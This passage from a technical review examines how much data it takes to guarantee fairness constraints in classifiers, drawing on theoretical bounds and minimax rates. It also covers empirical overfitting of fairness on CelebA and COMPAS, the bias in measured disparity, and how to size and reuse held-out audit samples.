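For a million classifiers, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,700 examples, whereas the general bound requires 88,000 to limit the gap in error to 0.01. If the best classifier has a small error L instead of none, the gap is of order √(L ln N / n) + ln N / n, and the saving disappears once L is much larger than ε.

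The sample requirement for equalized odds also falls, because a perfect classifier has true positive rates of 1 and false positive rates of 0, where the variance vanishes. If a classifier's overall error is at most αP, it misclassifies at most a share α of any cell whose own share is at least P, so its disparity is at most α. Setting ε = αP in the formula gives order 1/(αP) examples, which still includes the factor of 1/P. With α = 0.1 and a million classifiers, the employer needs about 8,400 applicants, a tenth of the 84,000 that the general bound requires.

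Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove a related result for equal opportunity in a harder setting, where an adversary may replace a fraction ρ of the training data. No algorithm can guarantee an excess error below order ρ, however much data it has. Their general algorithms need order 1/ρ² examples to reach that level, but when a perfect classifier exists, order 1/ρ is enough for a fixed P. Their method counts the qualified people whom a classifier misses in each group. A perfect classifier misses nobody, and when the miss rate is near zero, they can use concentration inequalities much tighter than Hoeffding's.

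Demographic parity does not benefit in this way. A perfect classifier selects everyone who is qualified. If that is half of each group, the variance is at its maximum, so the two-coin argument still applies and checking parity to within α takes order 1/(α²P) applicants. Konstantinov and Lampert likewise keep the slow term √(v/nP) in their bounds for demographic parity, even when one classifier is the best in the class for both accuracy and parity.

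The exception is when the employer knows beforehand that the same share of each group is qualified. A perfect classifier would then satisfy demographic parity. A classifier with error ε would have a disparity of at most ε/P_A + ε/P_B, where P_A and P_B are the groups' shares of the population, so the fast rate for error would carry over to disparity. But checking that the qualified shares are equal to within α is also a two-coin problem.

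Leaving out the complexity of the class, the sample sizes are of these orders:

| Tolerance on | Noisy labels | Perfect classifier in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Error (ε) | 1/ε² | 1/ε |
| Equalized odds (α) | 1/(α²P) | 1/(αP) |
| Demographic parity (α) | 1/(α²P) | 1/(α²P) |

With equal tolerances, equalized odds needs about 1/P times as much data as error in both columns. For demographic parity, the ratio rises to 1/(αP) when labels are noiseless. For example, at a tolerance of 0.01, the employer needs 1,700 applicants to control error across a million classifiers. The employer needs 27,000 members of group B, or 270,000 applicants, to tell a disparity of 0 from 0.01 for just one classifier that selects about half of each group. This is 160 times as many applicants, even though 1/P is only 10.

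The problem also remains for the other measures when labels are noiseless. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves a lower bound on the performance disparity between subgroups that holds even when a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists. With finite data, every learning procedure produces such disparity on some population, because sampling variability alone can cause it.

### Is constrained learning as hard as ordinary learning?

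Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that constraints do not make a learning problem harder. Their framework extends the standard definition of learnability. A class is learnable under constraints if some procedure can, with high probability, get within ε of the lowest error that the constraints allow while breaking no average constraint by more than ε. Their Theorem 1 states that, for bounded losses, a class is learnable under constraints exactly when it is learnable without them, which for classification means that its VC dimension v is finite. The procedure is to minimise the sample error subject to the constraints on the sample, and it succeeds with

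C (v + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

examples, the same formula as for ordinary learning.

This is consistent with the lower bounds because the theorem counts examples separately for each distribution in the problem, and the qualified members of group B have their own distribution. If the formula gives 10,000, the employer needs 10,000 applicants for the error and 10,000 qualified members of group B for that group's true positive rate, which means going through about 500,000 applicants. The theorem therefore leaves out the 1/P factor, which comes from the number of applicants the employer must go through to obtain the examples. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) restates the definition but still counts examples from the objective's distribution and the constraint's distribution separately.

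The theorem also leaves the constant C unspecified, so it cannot show whether a constraint doubles the sample requirement or leaves it unchanged. The formula has to cover the hardest populations, for which even ordinary learning takes order 1/ε² examples. It therefore doesn't capture the difference that arises with noiseless labels, which greatly reduce the number of examples needed for accuracy but not for demographic parity.

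The extra sample requirement also depends on the kind of fairness. Chamon and Ribeiro give the example of requiring that a prediction change little when someone alters a protected attribute, such as gender, in a person's record. If the requirement is an average over the whole population, everyone in the sample contributes to it, so there is no small cell. The claim that fairness needs no more data than accuracy is then much closer to literally true.

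### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Besides asking how much data it takes to keep disparity low, one can ask how much a limit on disparity reduces accuracy when data are finite. Statisticians answer this with a minimax rate, which is the excess error of the best possible algorithm on the worst population in some family. The excess is relative to the best classifier that meets the limit, so it excludes any loss of accuracy that the limit would cause even with unlimited data.

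Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, derive this rate for two groups when the classifier may use the group. The most accurate classifier under a disparity limit selects people whose probability of a positive label exceeds a threshold, and the threshold differs between the groups. An algorithm has to estimate the probabilities, as in any classification problem, and also the two thresholds, which without the constraint would both be 1/2. When the limit is binding, the excess error is of order

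n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)).

Here d is the number of features, β measures how smoothly the probability varies with them, and γ measures how few people are close to the threshold. The share of people within a distance x of the threshold is at most of order x^γ. The excess includes a penalty for disparity above the limit, since an unfair classifier can have a lower error than the best fair one. The first term is the ordinary rate, and the second comes from estimating the thresholds. To prove the second term, Zeng and colleagues construct two almost identical populations with different best thresholds, a more elaborate version of the two coins.

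The second term dominates only when γ > 1 + d/(2β). With four features and β = 1, for example, γ has to exceed 3. If γ is 1, the terms are n^(−1/3) and n^(−1), and the constraint doesn't affect the rate. If γ is 4, they are n^(−5/6) and n^(−5/8), so reducing the excess error to a tenth takes 40 times as much data, instead of 16 times without the constraint. Having few people near the threshold makes ordinary classification easy, but it makes the right threshold hard to locate, because moving it through a nearly empty region barely changes the selection rates. As with fast rates, the constraint increases the sample requirement most, relative to accuracy alone, in problems where accuracy alone needs few samples.

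When the most accurate classifier already meets the fairness limit, there is no extra term. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (2026) finds the same pattern for data spread over several servers with a privacy requirement. It splits the excess error into parts due to classification, privacy and fairness, and the fairness part appears only when the constraint binds.

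Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, require the true disparity in equal opportunity to be at most α with high probability at the actual sample size, not just in the limit of unlimited data. The effect on excess error depends on whether the classifier can use group membership as an input. If it can, the constraint shifts the decision boundary by a bounded amount, and the excess error falls at the ordinary rate, up to logarithmic factors, provided that 2βγ ≤ d.

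A classifier that cannot take group membership as an input, as when the law forbids using race in US college admissions, has to predict it from the other features. The shift can then be as large as order 1/α, which adds excess error of order 1/(α√n) on some populations. Keeping that excess below ε requires order 1/(α²ε²) examples, far more than either tolerance would require alone. If α is smaller than about 1/√n, the excess error may not shrink at all.

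These rates are not enough to determine how much data the employer needs. They depend only on n, and Hou and Zhang assume that the share of each group's positive cell is above some fixed constant, which hides the 1/P factor. The constants can also be very large. The safety margin in their proof is more than 9 for a cell of 400 people, although no disparity exceeds 1, and they use a much smaller margin in their simulations.

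For regression, *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model* (Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2022) finds a minimax error of order dM/n for d features and M groups, compared with d/n for ordinary linear regression. The factor M is weak evidence that parity itself requires more samples, because a linear model with separate coefficients for each group has dM parameters, and fitting those takes the same order of data without any constraint. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) defines the best achievable error by comparing only algorithms that reach exact parity as the sample grows. That definition captures the accuracy lost by requiring eventual parity, but it doesn't limit the disparity at any particular sample size.

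## Do trained models lose fairness on new data more than they lose accuracy?

The lower bounds use populations built to make an algorithm fail, so they cannot show how often algorithms fail on real data. In experiments, neural networks can lose ten times as much fairness as accuracy under equalized odds or equal opportunity when one cell is very small. But researchers have measured little or no such difference under demographic parity or with simpler models.

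### Blond men in CelebA

The clearest comparison uses CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-10, a small image-recognition network, to predict whether a person has blond hair, with men and women as the groups. The gap between training and test data was more than ten times as large for equalized odds as for error.

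The cell sizes help explain this. According to an earlier version of the paper, *FIFA* (2022), the training set has 162,770 photographs, of which 22,880 show blond women and only 1,387 (0.85%) show blond men. If the true positive rate for blond men is 14 points lower on new photographs and nothing else changes, the disparity can rise by 14 points while the error rises by only 0.12 points.

Deng and colleagues also trained a larger network, ResNet-18, with an equalized-odds constraint. They used a version of Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm that tries a grid of fixed penalties and keeps the classifier with the best trade-off. The table gives the results in percent. Balanced error is the average of the error rates for the two labels. Disparity here is the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates, rather than the larger difference.

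| Training | Tolerance | Balanced error, training → test | Disparity, training → test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 7.6 → 7.7 | 6.7 → 20.3 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 8.2 → 8.2 | 9.5 → 17.9 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 6.4 → 7.3 | 11.4 → 26.2 |
| FIFA | 1 | 9.4 → 10.7 | 5.3 → 2.8 |
| FIFA | 5 | 8.3 → 9.4 | 2.6 → 3.3 |
| FIFA | 10 | 8.7 → 10.4 | 3.1 → 2.7 |

With ordinary training, disparity was 8 to 15 points higher on the test set, while balanced error rose by less than one point. The test set contains only 180 blond men, so their true positive rate has a standard error of about 3 points. The increases in disparity are too large to be chance, but their sizes are uncertain. Each row shows the settings that did best on the test set, so the test figures look slightly better than they should.

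FIFA, the method that gives the paper its name, changes the training loss. It starts from a bound for networks that classify all their training data correctly. In this bound, each cell contributes a term proportional to

(1/γ) √(C/m),

where m is the number of people in the cell, C measures the complexity of the class, and γ is the margin, the smallest lead that the correct label's score has over the other label's. A larger margin can therefore compensate for a small m. If moving the decision boundary trades one label's margin against the other's, and only error matters, the bound is smallest when the margins are proportional to m^(−1/4). A label with a sixteenth as many people then gets twice the margin. FIFA adjusts this formula to include disparity and adds an extra margin for the smaller group within each label. During training it subtracts the required margin from the correct label's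 score, so the network has to classify people in small cells with room to spare.

This brought the test disparity down to about 3% but raised the balanced error from 7–8% to 9–11%. The gap between training and test results also became larger for error than for disparity. Balanced error rose by 1.1 to 1.7 points on the test set, whereas disparity rose by 0.7 points in one case and fell in the other two.

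Larger margins can also widen the accuracy gap they are meant to reduce. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained a face-recognition network with larger margins for women, whom the standard network recognised less accurately than men. On new photographs of people in the training set, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. On photographs of people the network had never seen, the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points, mostly because accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%.

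### When a network fits every training label

Many networks have enough parameters to classify their whole training set correctly. A network that does so has zero sample disparity under both equal opportunity and equalized odds, so the constraint no longer affects training. The error-free rival classifiers in Woodworth and colleagues' lower bound also have zero sample disparity under both criteria.

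Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) observed this on CelebA in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*. They used MinDiff, a method from Google's TensorFlow toolkit that penalises differences between the scores of blond men and blond women. In a network large enough to fit the data, training loss and training disparity both reached zero after about 20,000 steps, so the penalty had nothing left to reduce. The table shows average test results over ten runs, with equal-opportunity disparity in percentage points.

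| Network | Penalty | Test error | Test disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, cannot fit all labels | None | 4.7% | 48.8 |
| Small, cannot fit all labels | Strongest | 5.5% | 37.1 |
| Large, fits all labels | None | 5.0% | 42.5 |
| Large, fits all labels | Strongest | 5.4% | 41.6 |

The large network's error rose from 0 in training to about 5% on the test set, while its disparity rose from 0 to about 42 points. But without a penalty, its test disparity was lower than the small network's, so fitting the training labels did not make it less fair to new people. Fitting the labels did leave the penalty no training disparity to reduce, so the penalty had almost no effect, whereas it removed about 12 points in the small network.

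Deng and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks still had a balanced error of 6% to 8% and a disparity above zero on the training data, so the fairness constraint could still influence training. A perfect fit therefore does not expltheir results, and a network can lose fairness on new data well before it memorises its training set.

One remedy is to keep the training loss from reaching zero. Early stopping ends training when the loss on separate validation data starts to rise. Flooding reverses the training steps whenever the loss falls below a chosen level. To compare these methods, Veldanda and colleagues gave men and women different decision thresholds, chosen to keep the disparity within 10 points. The large network then had a test error of 6.1% with the penalty alone and 4.7% with either method added. On a second data set, of bird photographs, early stopping also worked well but flooding made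 little difference. Deng and colleagues had difficulty finding a good stopping point in their own ordinary training runs. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) instead applies the fairness constraint only while adjusting the last layer, which leaves far fewer parameters free to overfit.

Demographic parity does not have this problem. In the CelebA training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a network that fits every label has a demographic-parity disparity of 22 points. The constraint remains active and prevents the network from fitting every label.

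### Cases where fairness carried over

When Deng and colleagues replaced equalized odds with demographic parity and kept ordinary training, ResNet-18's disparity was about 3 points lower on the test set than in training at all three tolerances. Both selection rates are calculated from large groups, since even the smaller group, men, makes up 42% of the training set. The disparity probably fell because only 20% of the women in the test set are blond, compared with 24% in training, a change that would lower even a perfect classifier's disparity from 22 to 18 points. With more than 12,000 women in the test set, this difference is too large to be chance, so the official training and test sets are not samples from the same population, although the bounds assume they are. This mismatch may also explain part of the equalized-odds gap, if the blond men in the test set are harder to recognise.

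Logistic regression, a much simpler model, lost little fairness even under equalized odds. On Adult, a data set for predicting income from US census records, disparity changed by −0.04 to +0.3 points from training to test, while balanced error rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points, so the model lost slightly more accuracy than fairness. On Dutch census data it lost more fairness than accuracy, with disparity rising by about 0.6 points and balanced error by 0.1. These changes in disparity are smaller than the standard error of the smallest cell's rate, which is up to about 2 points for the 590 high-earning women in the Adult test set.

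### Noise in the measured disparity

Some reported fairness gaps are partly a product of the measurement. Suppose that a classifier selects exactly half of each group in the population, and that the employer tests it on 2,000 applicants, 200 of them in group B. The difference between the two measured selection rates averages zero, with a standard deviation of

√( ¼ × (1/200 + 1/1,800) ) ≈ 0.037.

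Disparity is the absolute value of this difference, so positive and negative deviations don't cancel. A normal variable with mean zero has an average absolute value of about 0.8 times its standard deviation (the exact factor is √(2/π)). The expected measured disparity is therefore about 0.03 even though the true disparity is zero. For true positive rates, measured on 40 and 360 qualified applicants, it would be about 0.07.

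Test error is a plain average, so it doesn't have this bias. Comparing a fairness gap with an error gap therefore tends to exaggerate the loss of fairness, especially when the training disparity is exactly zero. The bias matters only for small disparities, because once the true disparity is twice the standard deviation of its estimate, the measured disparity is on average less than 1% too high. The bias cannot explain the 42 points in Veldanda and colleagues' experiment or the 18 to 26 points in Deng and colleagues'. FIFA's measurements of about 3% are less reliable, because with so few blond men, noise alone would produce roughly 2%.

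Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) prove in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that several common summaries of the differences between groups have this upward bias. When the summary is the variance of the groups' rates, the expected estimate is the true variance plus the average sampling variance of those rates, so small groups inflate it most. Bootstrapping, which resamples the test data to obtain a confidence interval, adds further noise and makes the bias worse. In their example from the Adult data, the uncorrected measures showed a statistically significant disparity that was no longer significant after correction.

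The same bias complicates the experiment in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*. The experiment used COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend within two years, with men and women as the groups. It compared plain training with three methods that penalise demographic-parity disparity, using 1,050 runs for each point. All four methods showed a fairness gap, which was largest with little training data. Some fairness methods reduced the gap slightly, while others increased it, sometimes to twice its size under plain training.

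The paper defines population disparity as the average absolute disparity measured on a fresh sample of the same size, so it includes sampling noise. A method that reduces training disparity to zero will therefore show a gap between training and population disparity even if its classifier is fair in the population. If a fifth of 250 defendants are women and the classifier selects half of each group, noise alone produces an average measured disparity of 0.063. With 2,500 defendants, it produces 0.020. One method, DiffDP, had average test disparities of 0.056 and 0.026 at these two sizes. The experiment measured scores between 0 and 1, which usually vary less than yes-or-no decisions, so noise probably accounts for only part of these disparities. But a larger gap than under plain training doesn't show that a fairness method made the classifier less fair, because the method may only have lowered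 the training disparity further.

The paper also tested drawing half of every training batch from each gender. With 2,500 records, this lowered DiffDP's test disparity from 0.026 to 0.003 and a second method's from 0.098 to 0.008, but a third method's fell only from 0.136 to 0.126. At this sample size, a disparity as low as 0.003 is possible only if the scores differ little from person to person, so the DiffDP classifier may barely distinguish between defendants.

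In Cherepanova and colleagues' medical experiment, noise probably accounts for much of the reported unfairness. They trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen person with the condition a higher score than one without it. Without a fairness penalty, the average difference in AUC between men and women was 0.002 on the training set and 0.047 on the test set. With a penalty for equalized odds, the training difference was also 0.002, but the test difference was 0.087. They concluded that such penalties can make a network less fair. But the test set has only 234 images. If 30 of the roughly 117 images for each sex show a condition and the AUC is about 0.8, noise alone would produce an average difference of about 0.06.

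They also had a validation set of about 45,000 images, where the average difference was 0.007 both with and without the equalized-odds penalty. The AUC itself fell from about 0.95 in training to 0.75 in validation. So the network lost much more accuracy than fairness on this larger, more reliable sample.

Very small groups can determine a measured disparity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports an equalized-odds disparity of 1.000, the largest possible value, for a decision-tree model on 1,235 COMPAS test records. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test records, eight people in all, reduced the disparity to 0.296. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) warns that sample-size effects can hide disparities as well as exaggerate them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) treats measured disparities as noisy estimates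 and develops tests that also work for small groups.

Noise can even change which group appears to be at a disadvantage. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) trained text classifiers to predict people's occupations, using between 10,000 and 120,000 examples. For surgeons, the gender difference in true positive rates was negative in most samples but positive in some of the small ones. At the two smallest sizes, the test data contained only 41 and 115 predicted surgeons, so the sign changes may come from the measurement as much as from the training. Differences in selection rates were more stable because they are averaged over more people.

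### Comparing the measured gaps with the bounds

These results agree with the theory in direction. Fairness losses were largest in flexible networks under constraints that depend on a cell with less than 1% of the data, and they mostly disappeared when the cells were large or the model was simple.

The sizes of the gaps are much weaker evidence about the bounds. If both margins shrink like one over the square root of the number of people, the disparity margin for blond men should be about √(1/0.0085), or 11, times the error margin. The factor of "more than ten" in ResNet-10 is close to this, but probably by coincidence. The corresponding ratios for ResNet-18 with ordinary training range from 17 to about 170, because the gap in balanced error is close to zero and small changes in it alter the ratio greatly.

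The bound is vacuous for a network that can fit any labels, so no measured gap could contradict it. For simple models, the bound can be very loose. The smallest cell in the Adult training data has 1,179 people. For a cell of that size, the bound for the employer's modest hypothesis class is 33 percentage points, while the measured change in disparity was at most 0.3 points.

A direct test of the 1/P factor would train the same model on samples that vary in total size and, separately, in the share of the smallest cell, then measure disparity on a test set with thousands of people in that cell. The COMPAS experiment varied the total size, but measurement noise also shrinks like 1/√n, so a falling curve could reflect better measurement as well as less overfitting. The CelebA experiments used only one training set, with one cell share. Their networks are also small by 2026 standards (a standard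 ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters), so the measured ratios may not carry over to current models.

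## What changes when disparity is checked on data kept out of training?

An employer can measure disparity on people left out of the training data, as the CelebA experiments did. Suppose the employer randomly picks 10,000 of the 20,000 applicants as an audit sample, trains a classifier on the other 10,000, and uses the audit sample only to measure the finished classifier's disparity. The bound on the gap between measured and true disparity shrinks by a factor of more than five and no longer depends on the hypothesis class.

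### Why the complexity term disappears

The earlier margin of 0.34 for demographic parity had to hold for every classifier in H at once, because the same applicants' data were used to choose the classifier and to measure its disparity. The audit sample plays no part in that choice. The classifier is fixed once training ends, and the audited applicants are independent draws from the population, just as all 20,000 were for the old screening rule. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies within each cell, with no Rademacher term, even if the classifier is a neural network that has memorised its half of the data.

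The rest of the derivation stays the same, so a rate measured on m people has a margin of √( ln(4/δ) / 2m ), and the margin on the disparity is the sum of the two groups' margins. The audit sample contains about 9,000 members of group A, of whom 1,800 are qualified, and 1,000 members of group B, of whom 200 are qualified.

| Margin at 95% confidence | No split | Half for training, half for audit |
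|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.34 | 0.062 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Error, from the training bound | 0.080 | 0.114 |
| Error, measured on the audit sample | – | 0.014 |

Splitting the data widens the training bound on error. The employer doesn't need that bound to measure the classifier's error, because the audit sample does so to within 0.014. But the training bound also limits how far the chosen classifier can fall short of the best one in the class, and auditing the classifier doesn't reduce that shortfall. The shortfall is at most two margins, so the split raises its limit from 0.16 to 0.23.

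The same calculation applies to the CelebA networks. The test set has 180 blond men and about 2,400 blond women, which gives an equal-opportunity margin of 14 points for a network of any size. That margin is wide, but still narrow enough to confirm that a network with a test disparity of 42 points is unfair.

### Woodworth and colleagues' two lemmas

The single-classifier bound for equalized odds in Lemma 2 of Woodworth and colleagues' paper, 2√( ln(16/δ) / nP ), applies directly to an audit sample if n is greater than 8 ln(8/δ)/P.

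Under the condition on n, each cell has less than a δ/8 chance of containing fewer than half its expected number of members. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the cell's measured rate is off by more than half of the bound is at most another δ/8. Each cell therefore fails with probability at most δ/4, so the probability that any of the four cells fails is at most δ.

For the 10,000 audited applicants, Lemma 2 gives a margin of 0.34, whereas using the actual cell counts gives 0.15. Planning for half-empty cells makes the margin 1.4 times larger, and giving the larger cell the same margin as the smallest one adds another factor of 1.5. The rest of the difference comes from a finer division of δ.

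Lemma 1 describes a test that flags a classifier when its measured disparity exceeds α/2. The test needs 16 ln(32/δ)/(α²P) examples. With that many, the margin in Lemma 2 (with δ/2 in place of δ) is smaller than α/2, so the test is unlikely to flag a classifier with no disparity or to pass one with a disparity of at least α. With 10,000 applicants, the smallest α that meets this sample requirement is 0.72. The lemma doesn't cover classifiers with disparities between 0 and α, so a pass is evidence only that the disparity is below α.

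### How large an audit sample has to be

For demographic parity, the margin on n randomly drawn applicants is 6.24/√n. A margin of 0.05 therefore takes about 15,600 people, or 7,000 if the employer draws equal numbers from the two groups. Without a separate audit sample, it would take about 940,000. For equal opportunity, the same margin takes 78,000 people in a random sample, or 35,000 with equal numbers from each group. The employer at that point has to assess 17,500 people from each group to find 3,500 who are qualified.

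When disparity is checked on held-out data, whether fairness needs more data than accuracy depends on how the employer obtains the error guarantee. Measuring error to within 0.05 on held-out data takes 740 people, while auditing demographic parity takes 21 times as many and auditing equal opportunity about 105 times as many. Bounding the error from the training data alone takes 52,000 people for the employer's class, which is more than the demographic parity audit needs but less than the equal opportunity audit needs. With a somewhat richer class, whose complexity is above 6.3/√n instead of 5/√n, the training bound on error would need more people than either audit.

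The amount of labelled data left for training also depends on which measure is checked. Demographic parity compares selection rates, so the employer can audit it on applicants whose qualifications nobody has assessed and keep every labelled example for training. Checking equal opportunity or error requires labelled examples that are kept out of training.

These audit sizes are conservative. They allow for the worst case in both groups at once, but for a fixed classifier the difference between the two rates is a single sum of independent terms. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to that difference gives a margin of

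√( ln(2/δ) (1/m_A + 1/m_B) / 2 ),

which is 0.045 for demographic parity with the 10,000 audited applicants, instead of 0.062. A normal approximation reduces it further by using the actual variance of the decisions. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* proves that the measured difference in selection rates is approximately normal in large samples. Its procedure uses the resulting interval when each group has at least 30 people selected and 30 rejected, and otherwise switches to a Bayesian calculation. The table shows the audit size for a margin of 0.05 on demographic parity.

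| Method | Random sample | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding for each rate | 15,600 | 7,000 |
| Hoeffding for the difference | 8,200 | 3,000 |
| Normal approximation, both rates 50% | 4,300 | 1,500 |
| Normal approximation, both rates 20% | 2,700 | 1,000 |

The bottom rows are what most auditors would use in practice. Only the Hoeffding rows hold exactly at every sample size.

The required margin depends on how close the classifier's disparity is to the limit. If the legal limit is 0.05 and the true disparity is 0.04, the employer needs a margin of about 0.01 to show compliance. The first method in the table requires 390,000 randomly drawn applicants to reach that margin.

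Real audits often have far fewer people in the cells being compared. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares true positive rates by race on diabetes records, where the two smallest eligible groups had 43 and 31 positive cases. Even the tighter Hoeffding margin for cells of this size is 0.32, and the cases came from only 38 and 24 patients, so they were not fully independent. The paper also repeated audits of the same models under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. In one comparison, the pass-or-fail verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the sampling interval contained the 0.05 threshold, but in none of the 43 where it didn't. When an audit sample is too small to settle the verdict, the result can therefore depend on numerical settings that are unrelated to fairness.

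Sample size also matters more than access to a model's internals, at least for demographic parity. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained neural networks to estimate each classifier's demographic-parity disparity from 4 to 100 queries, half from each group. For estimators with at least 10,000 parameters, using more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing the classifier's raw scores and hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A small gain is expected, because disparity depends only on the classifier's outputs. The results don't show that 100 queries are enough for a guarantee, because the estimators had learned from more than a thousand similar classifiers with known disparities. Without that training data, the tighter Hoeffding margin for 50 people per group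 is 0.27.

*Fairness is in the details* (2025) reports that one of its tests gave stable results from about 1,000 annotated images. That test checks whether groups are equally represented in a face dataset, so the figure doesn't apply to measuring a classifier's disparity.

### How much data to hold out

Woodworth and colleagues also use the held-out data to correct the classifier. They split the data equally only for simplicity. The table gives the margins for other ways of dividing the 20,000 applicants.

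| Audit share | Error, training bound | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.114 | 0.062 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.180 | 0.049 | 0.11 |

The sum of the training margin and the audit margin is smallest when the employer holds out 40% of the data for the audit under demographic parity, or 53% under equal opportunity. An even split brings the sum within 2% of its minimum in both cases.

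The sum is a rough criterion, because the training bound can greatly overstate how much a simple model overfits. It usually makes more sense to work out the audit size from the required margin and train on the rest. The audit size doesn't grow with the total, so an employer with a million applicants needs to hold out only 1.6% of them for a margin of 0.05 on demographic parity. With 20,000 applicants, the same audit would leave 4,400 for training.

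The audit sample also doesn't have to include the same share of each group. Group B contributes three quarters of the demographic-parity margin, so most of the 9,000 audited members of group A do little to reduce it. Auditing only 3,000 of them raises the margin from 0.062 to 0.074 and leaves 6,000 more people for training. The employer then has to weight the training data so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Auditing 1,000 members of group B is a bigger problem, because it removes half of the training data for the group that already has the least. This may make the classifier less accurate for group B.

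### Using the audit sample more than once

The audit bound holds for one classifier that the employer finished before looking at the audit sample. Often the employer has several candidates and wants the one with the lowest measured disparity. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true equal-opportunity gap of 0.07 in group A's favour and select about half of the qualified people. The measured gap has a standard deviation of 0.037 on the audit sample. If the candidates' measurement errors are roughly independent, the lowest of the 20 measured gaps is about zero on average, so the chosen classifier looks fair even though its true gap is still 0.07.

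If the employer fixes the list of K candidates beforehand, uniform convergence over the list solves the problem by adding ln K to ln(4/δ) in each margin. For demographic parity, the margin rises from 0.062 for one candidate to 0.081 for 20, 0.100 for 1,000, and about double the one-candidate margin for a million.

The logarithmic bound no longer applies if the employer looks at the audit results, changes the classifier and audits it again on the same people. Each new classifier depends on the audit sample, so the sample gradually becomes training data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with 20,000 simulated people, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. Their analyst used half of the people for training and half as a holdout set, and kept only features whose correlation with the label had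 the same sign and was large enough in both halves. A classifier that combined 500 of these features was over 63% accurate on both halves, but its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random. The analyst had used the holdout set only to confirm correlations found in training, which many people would consider careful practice.

An employer would cause the same problem by dropping a feature whenever this lowers the audited disparity, or by using the audit sample to tune a fairness penalty or decide when to stop training. Such choices need a third set of data, usually called a validation set, so that the audit sample stays unused until the end.

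Repeated audits do more damage when the employer learns more from each one. Dwork and colleagues show this by counting the possible sequences of answers. Suppose an auditor reports only "pass" or "fail", and the employer keeps submitting new classifiers until one passes. The seventh classifier can depend on the audit sample only through the fact that the first six failed. The employer is therefore effectively submitting classifiers from a list fixed in advance, and 20 rounds give the same margin as 20 candidates, 0.081. If the auditor reports the disparity to two decimal places, each answer has about 100 possible values, and 20 rounds could lead to about 100¹⁹ different final classifiers. The same calculation gives a margin of 0.29, nearly as wide as the 0.34 without an audit sample.

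Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, a method for answering more detailed questions. It compares the training and holdout values of each quantity the analyst asks about. If they agree to within a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set. If they disagree, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget B. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of examples it needs grows with √B, up to logarithmic factors. The same team's earlier paper, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), describes a square-root dependence on the number of questions as nearly optimal for efficient methods that answer arbitrary questions about averages.

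To audit fairness, the employer would have to apply this guarantee within each cell, where its constants make the required sample impractically large. With 20 questions, a tolerance of 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.1 million people in the cell. If the employer fixed the 20 questions in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would require 334 people. Dwork and colleagues say their theoretical settings are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used much looser ones.

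Cross-fitting is another way to use the data more fully, because everyone in the data contributes to both training and auditing. The employer trains one classifier on each half, audits each on the other half, and then picks one of the two at random for each applicant. The demographic-parity margin is 0.067, slightly wider than before because two audits have to succeed. The guarantee doesn't cover a third classifier trained on all 20,000 applicants, since nobody has audited it. Cross-validation, which averages over several such splits, doesn't prevent the overfitting in Dwork and colleagues' experiment if the analyst uses the same data to choose the features and to test the result.

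### Returning no classifier when the test fails

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) builds the held-out test into the learning algorithm. The user chooses a measure of unfairness, a limit on it and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then splits the data in two. The linear regression version uses 20% to find a candidate that should predict well and is likely to pass the test, and the other 80% to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's unfairness. If this bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

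The size of the held-out sample affects the search as well as the test. While searching, the algorithm predicts the confidence bound each candidate would get on the held-out data, and it is designed to overestimate the bound's width. It therefore favours candidates some way inside the disparity limit, which sacrifices some accuracy.

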